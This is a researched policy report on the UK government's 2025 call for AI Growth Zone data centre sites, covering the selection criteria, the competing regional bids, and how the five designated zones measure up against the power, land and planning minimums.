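# The UK's 2025 call for AI Growth Zone sites: criteria, bidders and designations

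## The February 2025 call and what it asked for

An AI Growth Zone is an area that the UK government designates for large AI data centres and supports with power connections and planning. On 10 February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) invited councils, regional mayors, data centre developers and energy firms to propose sites. It asked for expressions of interest, which were short, non-binding proposals separate from the formal selection, and received more than 200. The call closed on 28 February, and DSIT opened formal applications on 30 April. The government had designated five zones by November 2026, according to *Data centres* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues.

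### Why the government wanted zones

Data centres are warehouse-like buildings full of computers. The industry measures their size by the most power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or, for large totals, gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW.

The idea of special zones for AI data centres came from DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford, chair of a public research-funding agency, wrote for the government. It was published on 13 January 2025. Clifford divided the computing power the country would need into a small publicly owned share, a share accessed through agreements with other countries, and a share that private firms would own and run in the UK. The zones were meant for the last of these. He argued that firms building AI data centres were looking for land and power, and that governments that kept pace with the market would get the investment. A zone could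 therefore offer faster planning approval and quicker access to clean power, while private capital would pay for the buildings. Clifford added that the government could steer the money towards areas with existing energy capacity, and gave "post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland" as examples.

The government accepted the recommendation the same day in a response also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2025). It named Culham in Oxfordshire, the campus of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), as the first zone, subject to a deal with a private partner. Culham was named before the call, so it did not compete in it. For the other zones, the government promised to set out a selection process by spring 2025 that would consider regional growth and energy needs.

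According to Clark and colleagues, the UK has about 2 GW of data centre capacity, and the government estimates that it will need around 6 GW by 2030. One 500 MW zone would equal a quarter of current capacity, and closing the gap would take eight such zones.

Both figures in that sum are uncertain. For 2024, DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025) counted 1.8 GW across about 330 data centres, while an earlier edition of *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2025) gave 1.6 GW. The 6 GW figure comes from DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) and refers to AI-capable capacity. The roadmap also notes that most existing British facilities serve general business computing and lack the density that AI work needs, so the real shortfall is probably larger than 4 GW. In preliminary modelling that DSIT commissioned, the consultancy McKinsey put 2030 demand at 5.1 to 8.5 GW and supply at 3.3 GW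 if the government did nothing. Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, a later tally based on the planning status of projects, puts the UK on course for 4.9 GW.

### Why power is the scarce input

A large data centre normally needs a grid connection, which is an agreed right to draw a stated amount of power from the electricity network from a stated date. Developers queue for these connections. According to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem, the power requested by projects in the queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024, three months before the February call, to 125 GW by June 2025. About 73 GW of that was for data centres, spread over roughly 315 projects. For comparison, peak demand across Great Britain was 45 GW in 2025.

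Much of this demand is speculative. Ofgem found that a place in the queue costs little to obtain and keep, so developers with no customer, no financing or no prospect of planning permission stay in it while viable projects wait behind them. As a remedy, it has proposed requiring data centre projects above 40 MW to put up a returnable commitment of about £237,500 to £712,500 per MW, or £119 million to £356 million for a 500 MW scheme.

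An alternative is behind-the-meter supply, in which power is generated at or beside the site and used there without passing through the public grid. This avoids much of the queue for a grid connection but requires someone to build a power station. In its November 2025 policy paper, *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, DSIT called timely grid connection "the single biggest blocker" to establishing zones.

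### Two tracks and a short deadline

DSIT wrote the call, the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025), for two audiences. It asked local and regional authorities in all four UK nations for sites that could host 500 MW or more of AI infrastructure, and it said what would particularly interest it:

- an existing power connection of 100 MW or more, or a clear path to one
- deindustrialised land and infrastructure suitable for redevelopment
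- nearby land for low-carbon generation and storage
- an existing technology or industrial base around which a wider cluster could form
- an authority willing to collaborate on ambitious planning and energy solutions

These were preferences. DSIT attached no list of evidence to them.

Developers and energy firms had to describe a project rather than a place. They had to show a path to a cluster of at least 500 MW by 2030, with rough timelines and milestones, and say what help they needed from government. DSIT also wanted to hear about possible partnerships with councils, or what the scheme would add to British AI beyond computing power, such as research, skills or new energy projects. Councils could therefore offer land and developers could propose schemes without partnering with each other.

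The call was open for 19 days. DSIT said it would use the responses to inform site selection and policy, and that formal selection would still open in the spring. It opened on 30 April, and applicants who wanted a decision in summer 2025 had to apply by the end of May. The process stayed open indefinitely after 1 June, and applicants the government rejected in the summer could reapply.

### 100 MW or 500 MW?

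Published accounts differ on how large a connection a site needed in February because the UK government gave two figures. In the call, it referred to connections of "100MW+". In its press release of the same day, *Government fires starting gun on AI Growth Zones*, it listed "a current capacity of 500+ MW" or a clear vision of how to increase capacity among the "key criteria". The law firm Ashurst repeated the higher figure in *AI is front and centre for regional authorities and government bodies*.

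The call's own figure of 100 MW is the one to trust, and it does not appear to be a later correction. The trade association techUK gave the same figure in *AI Growth Zones* (2025), a summary published while the call was still open. When the government edited its own *AI Growth Zones* (2025) notice page on 30 April, it put the invitation into the past tense and added that formal applications had opened, but it changed no criteria. Sites therefore did not need a 500 MW connection in February, though they had to be capable of growing to 500 MW. DSIT hoped they would already have 100 MW, but a clear path to 100 MW was enough.

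From 30 April the higher figure, 500 MW, became a threshold. In *Investors and local authorities gear up*, its press release for the launch, the UK government asked for access to existing connections of at least 500 MW or a clear plan to reach that capacity, and Computer Weekly (2025) reported the same requirement. Applicants could still propose a site without the power in place if they could show how it would reach 500 MW by 2030.

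### The formal criteria

The UK government's guidance for applicants, also titled *AI Growth Zones* (2025) and updated on 13 June, has four headings: technical feasibility, delivery feasibility, local impact, and the level of government support requested. The government did not weight them. All the minimum requirements fall under the first two.

| | Minimum | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 500 MW by 2030 | A letter from the network or system operator confirming a secured connection agreement or allocated capacity; or detailed technical documents for a credible behind-the-meter supply |
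| Water | Enough for 500 MW of AI infrastructure | Written confirmation from the local supplier of volumes, constraints and delivery dates |
| Land | 100 acres (about 40 hectares) available for construction by 2028 | Title deeds or similar proof of control, a site plan and, where the ground is not yet fit to build on, a plan of works with a budget and a responsible party |
| Planning | Permission in hand, or a deliverable plan for full consent by 2028 | A copy of the consent; or a document giving the site's status in the Local Plan, the state of consultation, a timetable and the risks |
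| Delivery team | Initial proposals | Team structure, key personnel, partners, resourcing and contingency plans |
| Local support | Backing from the relevant local authorities | Letters of support, evidence of engagement with local bodies, and an outline of how the applicant will work with central and local government |

On technical feasibility, the call required stronger proof of power from applicants relying on the grid than from those relying on their own generation. Grid applicants needed a secured agreement or formally allocated capacity, which others can legally verify. Applicants generating their own power could submit feasibility studies, memorandums of understanding with suppliers and a permitting timetable, none of which obliges anyone to deliver power. The test for these plans depended mostly on whether they were "credible", a term the government did not define.

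The grid letter was also less important than it appears. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which manages connections to the transmission network, said in response to an information request that it had received only one request for such a letter. NESO (2025) explained that a developer with a signed connection agreement already has a copy and would not necessarily need a letter too, and that DSIT could check the details with NESO if the applicant consented. NESO sent the one letter to the developer Apatura on 21 May, for its Ravenscraig project in Scotland. In it, NESO confirmed that Apatura held connection agreements, but Apatura was still working to modify them to include data centre demand. An assessor therefore had to read the paperwork closely to tell whether an agreement covered power for a data centre.

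The planning test was similarly flexible. Applicants had to show a believable route to planning consent by 2028, but they did not need to have permission, or even to have applied for it, in 2025. A site that took until 2028 to get consent would then have about two years to build and connect 500 MW. Under the same heading, the government said it would look favourably on sites that exceeded the minimums for power or land, and on sites with good fibre and mobile coverage, for which it set no minimum.

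On delivery feasibility, the government required a team and a supportive council, and preferred areas with little grid congestion. Applicants could document low congestion with a map of transmission capacity or a statement from their network operator. Developers could respond to the February call without speaking to the council, but a formal application required letters of support, which gave councils something close to a veto over private schemes.

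None of the **local impact** criteria were compulsory. The government would look favourably on sites that strengthened nearby research and industry, brought measurable benefits to residents, or lay near land suited to low-carbon generation and storage. It encouraged applicants to supply job forecasts, training commitments, university partnerships and plans for regenerating brownfield land. It also reserved the right to consider whether a zone would displace other strategically important development. On a literal reading, an applicant could leave most of this section blank and still meet every minimum requirement, but it would presumably lose to a rival that had filled it in.

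**Government support.** Applicants had to list what they wanted from ministers, which barrier each request would remove and how much time it would save. They could ask for regulatory flexibility, planning assistance and coordination between agencies. But the UK government warned that its "ability to accelerate power connection timelines is extremely limited", and that sites relying mainly on the government to secure a power connection, or to bring the connection date forward considerably, were "unlikely to be viable".

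The scheme's main attraction was help with power, and in February the UK government had promised to work with network operators to "rapidly scale" each zone to 500 MW or more. But the criteria it later published required applicants to have secured the power themselves, or to be most of the way there. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The UK formalises pathway for AI Growth Zones designation*, expected the 500 MW threshold to cut the field considerably and advised that bids relying on the state for a connection would likely fail. In November 2025 DSIT announced plans to reserve grid capacity for zones and to give them capacity that other projects give up, but applicants in the first round could not count on any such mechanism.

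### From preferences to tests

The government turned some of its February preferences into requirements in the formal process. In February, it hoped for sites with a 100 MW connection and a willingness to collaborate on planning, and developers could suggest a partnership with a council. The formal process required proof of 500 MW by 2030, a documented route to planning consent by 2028, and a signed letter for the council partnership. It also set minimum requirements for water and acreage, which the February call had not mentioned. Low-carbon power and an existing industrial base remained preferences.

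In February the UK government promised to put "particular focus" on deindustrialised areas, but the formal guidance gave them less emphasis and did not use the word "deindustrialised". The closest equivalent was the regeneration of brownfield or underused land, which the government listed as one of four possible local benefits under the heading that set no minimum requirements.

Clifford's proposal assumed that regeneration and speed go together, because some post-industrial towns already have energy capacity. He is right where a closed steelworks or power station still has a usable grid connection, and there the power test favours the places the government said it wanted to help. But places with the strongest claim on regeneration money could easily fail on readiness, because a former industrial site can also come with contaminated ground and no agreement to draw power at anything like the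 scale of a data centre. The owner of such a site had to produce a funded plan to make the land fit for building by 2028, ideally one the environmental regulator had agreed, while also securing 500 MW through a connection queue that had just tripled.

techUK had noticed a related strain in February, when DSIT asked for deindustrialised areas and, in the same list, for regions with an existing technology or industrial base. It took this as a sign that the government wanted the greatest impact for its investment, at least in that round. Clean power pulled against speed as well. The minimum for behind-the-meter supply included no limit on carbon, so an applicant could in principle meet it with gas turbines and give up only the credit for low-carbon energy.

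The summer deadline also favoured applicants whose sites were already well advanced. Nobody can negotiate a grid agreement, title to 100 acres and a water supply from scratch in a month, so nearly every applicant who filed by the end of May 2025 needed to have most of these before the government published the criteria.

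## Who responded, and how the regions competed

The call for sites drew more than 200 expressions of interest from public bodies and companies. The UK government gave the total in its press release of 30 April 2025, *Investors and local authorities gear up*, but several outlets reported it as a count of local authorities. Their headlines included *Government bags 200 bids from local authorities wanting AI growth zones* in Computer Weekly (2025), *More than 200 local authorities bid to become an AI Growth Zone* in the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood (Villegas, 2025), and *200 Local Authorities Apply to Be AI Growth Zones* on the technology site Digit (Greenberg).

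It is very unlikely that the 200-odd responses came from 200 different local authorities. The UK has about 380 principal councils, so more than half of them would have had to find a site for 500 MW of computing within 19 days. DSIT had also invited developers and energy firms, and at least one company did respond. According to *Artificial Intelligence Growth Zone bid aims to attract skills and jobs*, the South Yorkshire Mayoral Combined Authority proposed Doncaster, and the AI firm Automated Analytics sent a second submission for the same city. Neither came from the city council. The UK government may have encouraged the misreading, because the subheading of its February press release mentioned only local authorities.

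DSIT does not appear to have published a list of respondents. Villegas noted the lack of one in April 2025, and ministers have since given Parliament totals without a breakdown by region or type of bidder. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 10 September, the AI minister said that DSIT had received 56 formal proposals (Narayan, 2025). That is about a quarter of the February figure, which fits Slaughter and May's prediction that the 500 MW threshold would reduce the number of bidders. But the UK government's *AI Growth Zones (open for applications)* invited any regional authority, council or firm to apply, so some of the 56 may not have responded in February.

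Ministers have also conflated the stages. Narayan told Parliament that "the application process" had opened in February 2025. In January 2026 the UK government listed Culham among four zones confirmed after "a formal application process", although it had chosen Culham before it invited anyone to apply.

### The bids that can be named

Only bidders that publicised their bids can be named, so this account probably over-represents elected mayors and developers looking for investors. Most of the named bidders were in northern England and central Scotland. Northern Ireland's business-advice service advertised the call to councils and firms in *Expressions of interest open for AI Growth Zones*, but no bidder there seems to have publicised its bid. No unsuccessful bidder in Wales seems to have done so either.

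| Place | Who led the bid | Power | Land | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teesworks, Redcar | South Tees Group (the landowner) and the Tees Valley mayor | Over 1 GW | 124 acres | Not designated |
| Hartlepool and Darlington | Hellens Group, a data centre operator and an investment firm | Over 450 MVA | Over 110 acres at one of two sites | Not designated |
| Drax, North Yorkshire | York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority, with the power station's owner | About 4 GW of grid access | Estate of over 1,000 acres | Not designated; data centre planned |
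| Northern Lincolnshire | North Lincolnshire Council and the developer Greystoke | 1.5 GW, later 2.5 GW | Four sites | Not designated; two data centre schemes have permission |
| Doncaster | South Yorkshire Mayoral Combined Authority; Automated Analytics | No figure given | No figure given | Not designated |
| Ravenscraig, North Lanarkshire | The developer Apatura | 550 MW | 160 acres | Not chosen |
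| Chapelhall, North Lanarkshire | DataVita, HFD Group and CoreWeave | 500 MW | About 520 acres | Designated as Lanarkshire |

Several bidders were competing with their neighbours. Tees Valley and North Lanarkshire each produced two bids, and three more came from Yorkshire and the Humber. The Hull and East Yorkshire Combined Authority says its mayor wrote to the government in support of two neighbouring areas, one of them Drax.

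Nearly all of the bidders made electricity their main selling point, but they were offering different things. Apatura offered grid connections at Ravenscraig, a former steelworks near Glasgow. Scottish Financial Review's *£3.9bn giant green AI data centre plan for Ravenscraig* (2025) put their capacity at 550 MW, due by 2030, although Apatura was still modifying the connection agreements in May 2025 to cover a data centre's demand.

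In *Council bids to bring artificial intelligence growth zone to northern Lincolnshire*, North Lincolnshire Council supported its bid by pointing out that the area generates 20% of the UK's electricity. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because power stations and offshore wind farms mostly feed the national network. A data centre next door still needs a grid connection or a behind-the-meter supply.

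Drax power station could offer generation and a grid connection on one site. The York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority called it the country's largest single source of renewable power and promised a path to the world's first carbon-negative data centre (*York and North Yorkshire stands ready to deliver pioneering AI Growth Zone*). Drax burns wood pellets, so that promise depends on capturing the carbon dioxide. The authority said a zone would help to develop the technology for this. Analysts call the plant Britain's biggest emitter of carbon dioxide (Stan, 2026, *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station*).

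The Hartlepool and Darlington partnership had secured more than 450 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of electrical capacity. One MVA delivers at most 1 MW. Bdaily's *Local MP supports AI Growth Zone bid* (2026) reported that this met DSIT's thresholds, but the published minimum was 500 MW by 2030, so the partners probably still needed to secure more power.

Three bidders offered steel sites: the former works at Redcar and Ravenscraig, and unused ground at British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe. DSIT had asked for such places in February, yet it has chosen none of the three. It did choose the former Blyth Power Station in Northumberland, as Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East* reported. There are too few cases to conclude that power stations beat steelworks because they have better grid connections, and Drax, another power station, has not been successful either.

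Universities and skills were secondary in most bids. The University of York offered its research on AI safety, and Doncaster's backers talked about local AI firms, training and a new digital hub. The formal criteria set no minimum for any of these. They did set other minimums, but Doncaster's backers announced no site or amount of power that could have met them.

The bidders' economic forecasts deserve little weight. York and North Yorkshire forecast £85 billion of growth across the whole of Yorkshire and the Humber and claimed 15% of the UK's AI growth by 2035, but the authority's announcement included no calculation for either figure. North Lincolnshire Council first proposed 1.5 GW and £15 billion of investment. By the time local MPs backed the scheme, the offer had grown to 2.5 GW, according to the BBC's *Bid to make North Lincolnshire an AI growth zone*. Hello Rayo's *Cross-party backing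 for North Lincs AI Growth Zone* reported that this would nearly double the UK's current capacity, and put the new investment total at more than £20 billion, with the first 500 MW promised for 2029.

### Teesworks and the hydrogen plant

Teesworks looked like the favourite. Ben Houchen, the Tees Valley mayor, had been to Downing Street to talk about AI the week before the call opened, according to City AM's *Call for UK regions to bid to become AI Growth Zones*. On 8 April 2025, three weeks before DSIT opened the formal contest, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, backed Teesworks in a letter, writing that the government would put "its full weight behind" the site and Teesside airport becoming a zone. Jones (2025), in *Why hasn't Teesworks been granted AI Growth Zone status?*, points out that the letter can also be read as an offer to help make the site suitable.

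However, BP already planned to build a hydrogen plant, H2Teesside, on part of the same land. Houchen had welcomed that project in 2021, according to The Teesside Lead, a local newsletter. BP had applied for a development consent order in March 2024, according to *H2Teesside vs South Tees Data Centre*, an account of the dispute by the law firm CMS. This national planning permission, decided in this case by the energy secretary, would have let BP buy the land compulsorily. BP expected the plant to deliver more than 10% of the government's 2030 hydrogen target.

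In June 2025 South Tees Group asked Redcar and Cleveland Council to approve detailed plans for a data centre of 462,419 square metres. BP objected that its footprint overlapped with that of a hydrogen plant, and that the safety zone around the plant would rule out the data centre. The council approved the plans anyway on 1 August, which Jones notes was also the last day for submissions to the energy secretary, Ed Miliband.

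Under DSIT's guidance, the government could consider whether a zone would displace other strategically important development. A plant that would supply a tenth of a national target surely qualifies. There is no public record of DSIT applying this provision to Teesworks, but in September 2025 it named Blyth and Cobalt Park, in the neighbouring North East authority, and left Teesworks out. Jones raised the possibility that ministers had favoured a Labour mayor over a Conservative one, but after talking to people in government, Jones got the impression that the Teesside zone was on hold until the hydrogen decision.

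The government postponed the decision twice, and Miliband never had to make it because BP withdrew on 1 December 2025, three days before the new deadline. According to CMS, BP cited the council's consent for the data centre and weakening demand for hydrogen on Teesside. Houchen said the withdrawal cleared the way for the data centre, the BBC reported in *Teesside can be heart of UK tech, mayor says*. The dispute over land may explain why Teesworks missed the first round, but it does not explain why the government had still not designated the site by November 2026, eleven months after BP left.

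### Data centres without a zone

Drax is trying to build a data centre without AI Growth Zone designation. In November 2026 it announced a plan with the investor Brookfield and Qai, a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Stan describes a first phase of up to 100 MW from early 2028, powered by the grid, and a second of 500 MW between 2028 and 2031, powered directly by Drax's own generators. The first phase has no tenant, planning permission or final investment decision, and the second needs the government's consent under the subsidy contract for Drax's biomass power.

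On that timetable, Drax might not reach 500 MW until 2031, so even Britain's largest power station could have struggled to meet the 2030 minimum, though zone status might have brought the date forward. Drax still has political support despite not being designated. It published its announcement with a statement from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury welcoming the investment.

Northern Lincolnshire is further ahead on planning. The council announced in *Billions of pounds of AI investment could bring hundreds of skilled jobs* that it had approved a campus at Elsham that could attract up to £10 billion. Another scheme, Humber Tech Park, already had outline permission. Computer Weekly's *Enormous AI growth zone datacentre gets planning approval* put Elsham's demand at 1 GW and wrongly described North Lincolnshire as one of the government's AI Growth Zones. Ministers called the bid a "high-potential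 opportunity" and opened detailed talks, according to the council's *North Lincolnshire charges ahead in race to power Britain's AI future*. Lepone (2026) reported in *North Lincolnshire reveals progress in AI growth* that the council was still asking for designation in August 2026.

A council that already has planning permission and private investors probably still wants a zone to help secure power. The developers at Elsham expect to generate only about 50 MW on site, which leaves roughly 950 MW to come from elsewhere, and DSIT has announced plans to reserve grid capacity for designated zones.

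### The making of the Lanarkshire bid

Apatura put Ravenscraig forward in May 2025, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Plan to transform former Ravenscraig steelworks into green AI data centre*. In October the company was still waiting for DSIT's decision, as Project Scotland's *Plans progress for build of £3.9 billion AI energy campus in Ravenscraig* (2025) reported. On 29 January 2026 the government chose Chapelhall, a site near Airdrie in the same council area as Ravenscraig, where the data centre operator DataVita and its parent, HFD Group, planned a campus with the AI cloud company CoreWeave.

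In its response to a freedom of information request, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Growth Zone correspondence* (2026), the Scottish Government confirmed that it held the application and that a third party had produced it, but withheld the text as commercially sensitive. It released a due diligence paper that its officials had drafted "to support an AI Growth Zone bid". The officials redacted passages on other proposed sites, so they had evidently considered several places. They also listed a meeting with DataVita and CoreWeave in December 2025, a month before designation, described as an "introductory discussion" of the proposal.

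The bid therefore probably came in after the February call, through the formal process DSIT had left open. An introductory meeting in December would be strange if the Scottish Government had been supporting the proposal since the spring. This evidence is indirect, because DataVita could have approached DSIT months earlier without involving the Scottish Government. The date on the application would help settle when the bid was submitted, but the Scottish Government has withheld the document.

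The Herald's *Secret talks ahead of planned Lanarkshire AI data centre* reported that, after the meeting, DataVita lodged pre-application planning notices on 19 January for two sites totalling 212 hectares. The next day a board member of NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency, emailed its chair and chief executive on the developers' behalf to arrange a meeting. The board member added, in confidence, that the developers expected designation as "Scotland's first and only AI Growth Zone" on 29 January, and the designation came that day.

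A local conservation group, which obtained the emails, complained that developers were talking to public bodies while residents knew nothing. HFD replied that any responsible developer would consult the nature agency early, and that the planning notices had started the public process before the announcement. The notices did come first, but only by ten days, and residents could not have learned from a notice about a data centre that the government was about to designate a zone.

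The choice of land is harder to explain, because The Herald describes the land in DataVita's notices as predominantly green belt, whereas Ravenscraig is a brownfield site whose steelworks closed in 1992. In *Plans welcomed for North Lanarkshire* (2026), the leader of North Lanarkshire Council presented the zone as a revival for the former centre of Scottish heavy industry, a fair description of the district but not of the green-belt land.

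Power supply may have decided the choice between DataVita's site at Chapelhall and Apatura's at Ravenscraig. DataVita proposed to supply Chapelhall from its own wind and solar parks over private cables, while Apatura's grid agreements had still needed changes the previous May. There is less evidence that the Scottish Government favoured one developer over the other. It said in *Decision to include a data centre as part of the Ravenscraig regeneration* (2026) that it had held no meetings about the Ravenscraig data centre with five named organisations, including the council and the site's owner. But the information request it was answering had not covered meetings with Apatura, and officials had a presentation that included three slides on Apatura's Ravenscraig plans.

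## The five designated zones, compared with the criteria

The government chose Culham in January 2025. According to the figures UKAEA has released, the site would have failed the later minimums for both power and land. The government then designated the North East in September 2025, North Wales and South Wales in November, and Lanarkshire in January 2026.

### Culham

Culham's main attraction was the high-voltage grid connection freed by the closure of the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment that needed huge bursts of electricity. UKAEA (2024), in *Partnership opportunity for a Mission led AI & Simulation Supercomputing Centre*, was offering that supply to data centre operators six months before the Action Plan. The site had plots of up to 38,000 square metres (about nine acres) and up to 100 MW of spare capacity from mid-2026.

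UKAEA put the site's supply at 575 MW at peak and 144 MW steady. The steady figure is the relevant one because a data centre runs day and night, unlike JET, which ran in short pulses.

On 14 February 2025, four days into the call for other sites, UKAEA sought investors for a data centre at Culham, which would start with about 10 acres and about 100 MW (*Mission Led AI Data Centre and a Strategic Investment Partnership Funder*, UKAEA, 2025). It wanted up to 20 MW of that, or equivalent services, to be available for research. From April, other applicants had to show 100 acres and 500 MW by 2030, so Culham was starting with about a tenth of the land and a fifth of the power. Even at its planned density of 10 MW per acre, twice what the criteria imply, it would need 50 acres to reach 500 MW.

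Culham's plan to grow is vague. In February UKAEA repeated the government's commitment to scale each zone up to 500 MW. By August, in its *Invitation to Express Interest*, it was only exploring whether to release more land and allow a data centre above 100 MW, "potentially up to a maximum limit of 500MW", and it gave no date. Other applicants had to propose at least 500 MW, which is the most Culham might reach. Culham fits the February call much better, since DSIT was then hoping for an existing 100 MW connection and a technology base to build on.

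UKAEA approached the market in July 2024, February 2025 and August 2025. In the August round, it planned to invite selected investors to the next stage that October, but it does not appear to have named a partner since. It appointed the data centre developer SUB1 in 2025, but as an adviser. SUB1 describes its work as advice on data centre requirements, power consumption and contact with industry, and a UKAEA director called the company "our consultant".

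The most concrete project so far is Sunrise, a £45 million supercomputer for fusion research. The government's *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* called it a "key first step" towards the zone. Sunrise draws 1.4 MW, about a seventieth of the first 100 MW. The government aimed to have it running in June 2026, but Culham Campus' *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026) gives the date as October. In September, UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) announced a plan to connect it to a computing platform at Princeton.

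Culham's commercial data centre is still a proposal. On 30 November 2026, more than 22 months after the government named the zone, Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026) listed it as one of three proposed data centres in the county, with those at Bicester and Kidlington.

### The North East

In April 2025 the UK government promised to announce the first hosts "this summer". It missed that deadline by a few weeks, naming the North East in September as part of a technology partnership with the United States. It did not name the other three zones until November and January.

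The North East zone's two main sites are Cambois, near Blyth in Northumberland, and Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside. Corner (2026), in *Is Blyth’s data centre another false dawn?*, recounts how the start-up Britishvolt promised a battery factory at Cambois with 3,000 jobs, then collapsed in January 2023 and made about 250 people redundant. A rescue by an Australian firm also failed, and in 2024 the receivers sold the site to the investment company Blackstone, which planned a £10 billion data centre campus.

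Blackstone is a much safer owner than a start-up without a product, but part of the campus it is developing through its data centre company, QTS, would be finished after the 2030 deadline. Stellium Datacenters' *Cobalt Park data centre campus has the power and connectivity* (2025) gives a reported delivery period of 2028 to 2035 for the site.

The planning test was easier to meet. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) notes that ten large data centres in the region had planning permission by March 2025, six months before designation and three years before the government's deadline for consent.

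The government said in *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* that the North East zone could attract up to £30 billion. According to North Tyneside Council's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched*, Blackstone had committed £10 billion of this, and the other £20 billion would have to come from future partners.

Cobalt Park already had a data centre campus, run by Stellium. The council expected it to be a key site for Stargate UK, a computing project by OpenAI, Nvidia and the British firm Nscale. The companies planned to install 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, rising to 31,000 over time, across several sites. Assuming about 2 kW per chip including cooling, all 31,000 would need only roughly 60 MW, so the zone depends on Cambois for most of its power capacity.

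There is little sign of new computing capacity yet. In November 2026, Corner still described the Cambois campus as a plan. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, a review written after August 2026, credits the North East with a regional skills target and programmes for students and teachers, but mentions no new computing capacity there.

### North Wales and South Wales

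On the public evidence, North Wales is even further from the criteria than Culham. In *AI Growth Zones to create thousands of jobs*, the UK government named two sites on 13 November 2025: Prosperity Parc, a former aluminium works on Anglesey, and Trawsfynydd in Gwynedd, which has a closed nuclear power station. The government gave no figure for the zone's power, land or investment, and was still looking for an investment partner.

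The ferry company Stena Line leads the zone with regional partners including Anglesey's council and Bangor University. None of them is a leading technology company or data centre operator, as Data Centre Review's *New North Wales AI Growth Zone promises to create 3,400 jobs* pointed out. Stena Line owns Prosperity Parc and proposed a £1 billion data centre there in late 2024. BeBeez reported that the zone appeared to build on this scheme, which had no timetable or customer and still lacked full approval.

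The government emphasised the zone's closeness to Wylfa, where it plans three small modular reactors (nuclear reactors built largely in factories). IBTimes UK's *UK's £100B AI Growth Zones Aim to Tackle Record Welsh Unemployment* presented the reactors as important to meeting the 500 MW requirement. But the government hopes they will supply the grid from the mid-2030s, about five years too late for the 2030 test. As in northern Lincolnshire, the zone would still need a grid connection even with power stations nearby.

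The government expected to agree a deal with an investor "in the coming months", but a year later it does not appear to have announced one. Spridgeon (2026), in *Protest planned over huge AI data centre at former factory site*, reported a petition with more than 22,000 signatures against a different scheme in Gwynedd, a data centre at the former Ferodo factory near Caernarfon. The factory is not one of the zone's two named sites, but this opposition could make local politicians more cautious about Trawsfynydd.

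South Wales is much better placed because it already has an operator with a working campus. The zone covers several sites along the M4 motorway from Newport to Bridgend, including a former Ford engine plant. In *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, the UK government named Vantage Data Centers and Microsoft as partners, announced £10 billion of investment and said the zone could reach more than 1 GW by the early 2030s. That is more than twice the 500 MW minimum, but it is unclear from that date whether the zone will reach the minimum by 2030.

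The same press release says work was under way to find an investor, so some of the £10 billion was probably not yet committed. The sum is low for 1 GW. A week earlier the government had equated 4 GW with £109 billion, or about £27 billion per gigawatt. The South Wales figure may leave out the chips, which can cost more than the buildings.

In August 2026 Vantage signed an agreement with the AI cloud company Nebius to install Nvidia hardware at Newport. Telecompaper's *Nebius, Vantage announce AI infrastructure deployment in South Wales* called it the zone's first announced commercial commitment to take capacity. *A new industrial revolution is rising on south Wales's old factory floors* (Peters, 2026) reports that the larger campus at Bridgend was still to come in September. It also mentions a newly approved data centre at Margam, which is west of Bridgend and outside the corridor the government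 described.

### Lanarkshire

DataVita and CoreWeave plan up to 500 MW of computing in Lanarkshire, with £8.2 billion of private investment. The AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026), gives no date for reaching 500 MW. It describes a site of 9,000 acres, about 17 times the area in DataVita's planning notices. The larger figure presumably includes land for wind and solar power.

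Scottish Financial Review's *DataVita AI Zone aims for £8bn investment, 3,400 jobs* (2026) puts the planned renewable supply at more than 1 GW. British onshore wind farms average less than a third of their maximum output over a year, and solar farms about a tenth, so 1 GW of capacity would average around 300 MW at best. The campus would need grid power or some other backup to run 500 MW of computing around the clock.

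Lanarkshire has nevertheless made the most visible progress. In August 2026 the government announced a £300 million package for the zone (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). The money comes from five lenders, including ING, Santander and the Scottish National Investment Bank. The National Wealth Fund, a public investment body, is guaranteeing £202 million of it. Separately, Dell is moving its Scottish team to an office in the zone's innovation park.

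DataVita will use the money to expand its existing data centre, DV1, and build a second. Its managing director said that work was well advanced and that customers had contracted for every megawatt. The package is less than 4% of the promised £8.2 billion, so most of the 500 MW still needs financing.

### The public evidence side by side

| Zone | Power (minimum 500 MW by 2030) | Land (minimum 100 acres) | Planning and building in late 2026 |
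|---|---|---|---|
| Culham | About 100 MW at first; up to 500 MW under study | At least 10 acres | Commercial data centre still a proposal |
| North East | Cambois campus due in stages, 2028 to 2035 | Former Britishvolt site, plus Cobalt Park | Permissions date from March 2025; Cambois campus still planned |
| North Wales | No figure in the announcement | Two sites, no area in the announcement | No investment partner announced |
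| South Wales | Over 1 GW by the early 2030s | Several sites, no area in the announcement | First customer at Newport; Bridgend still to come |
| Lanarkshire | Up to 500 MW | 9,000 acres in total; about 520 in planning notices | Expansion of the existing data centre under way |

None of the power figures in the table is a firm commitment to 500 MW by 2030. Applicants may have given DSIT better evidence in private, such as connection agreements. The North Wales sites could also be stronger than they look, because a smelter and a nuclear power station both need high-capacity grid connections, and some of that equipment may still be usable.

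### What designation brings

DSIT set out the benefits of zone status in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* on 13 November 2025 and claimed that they could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

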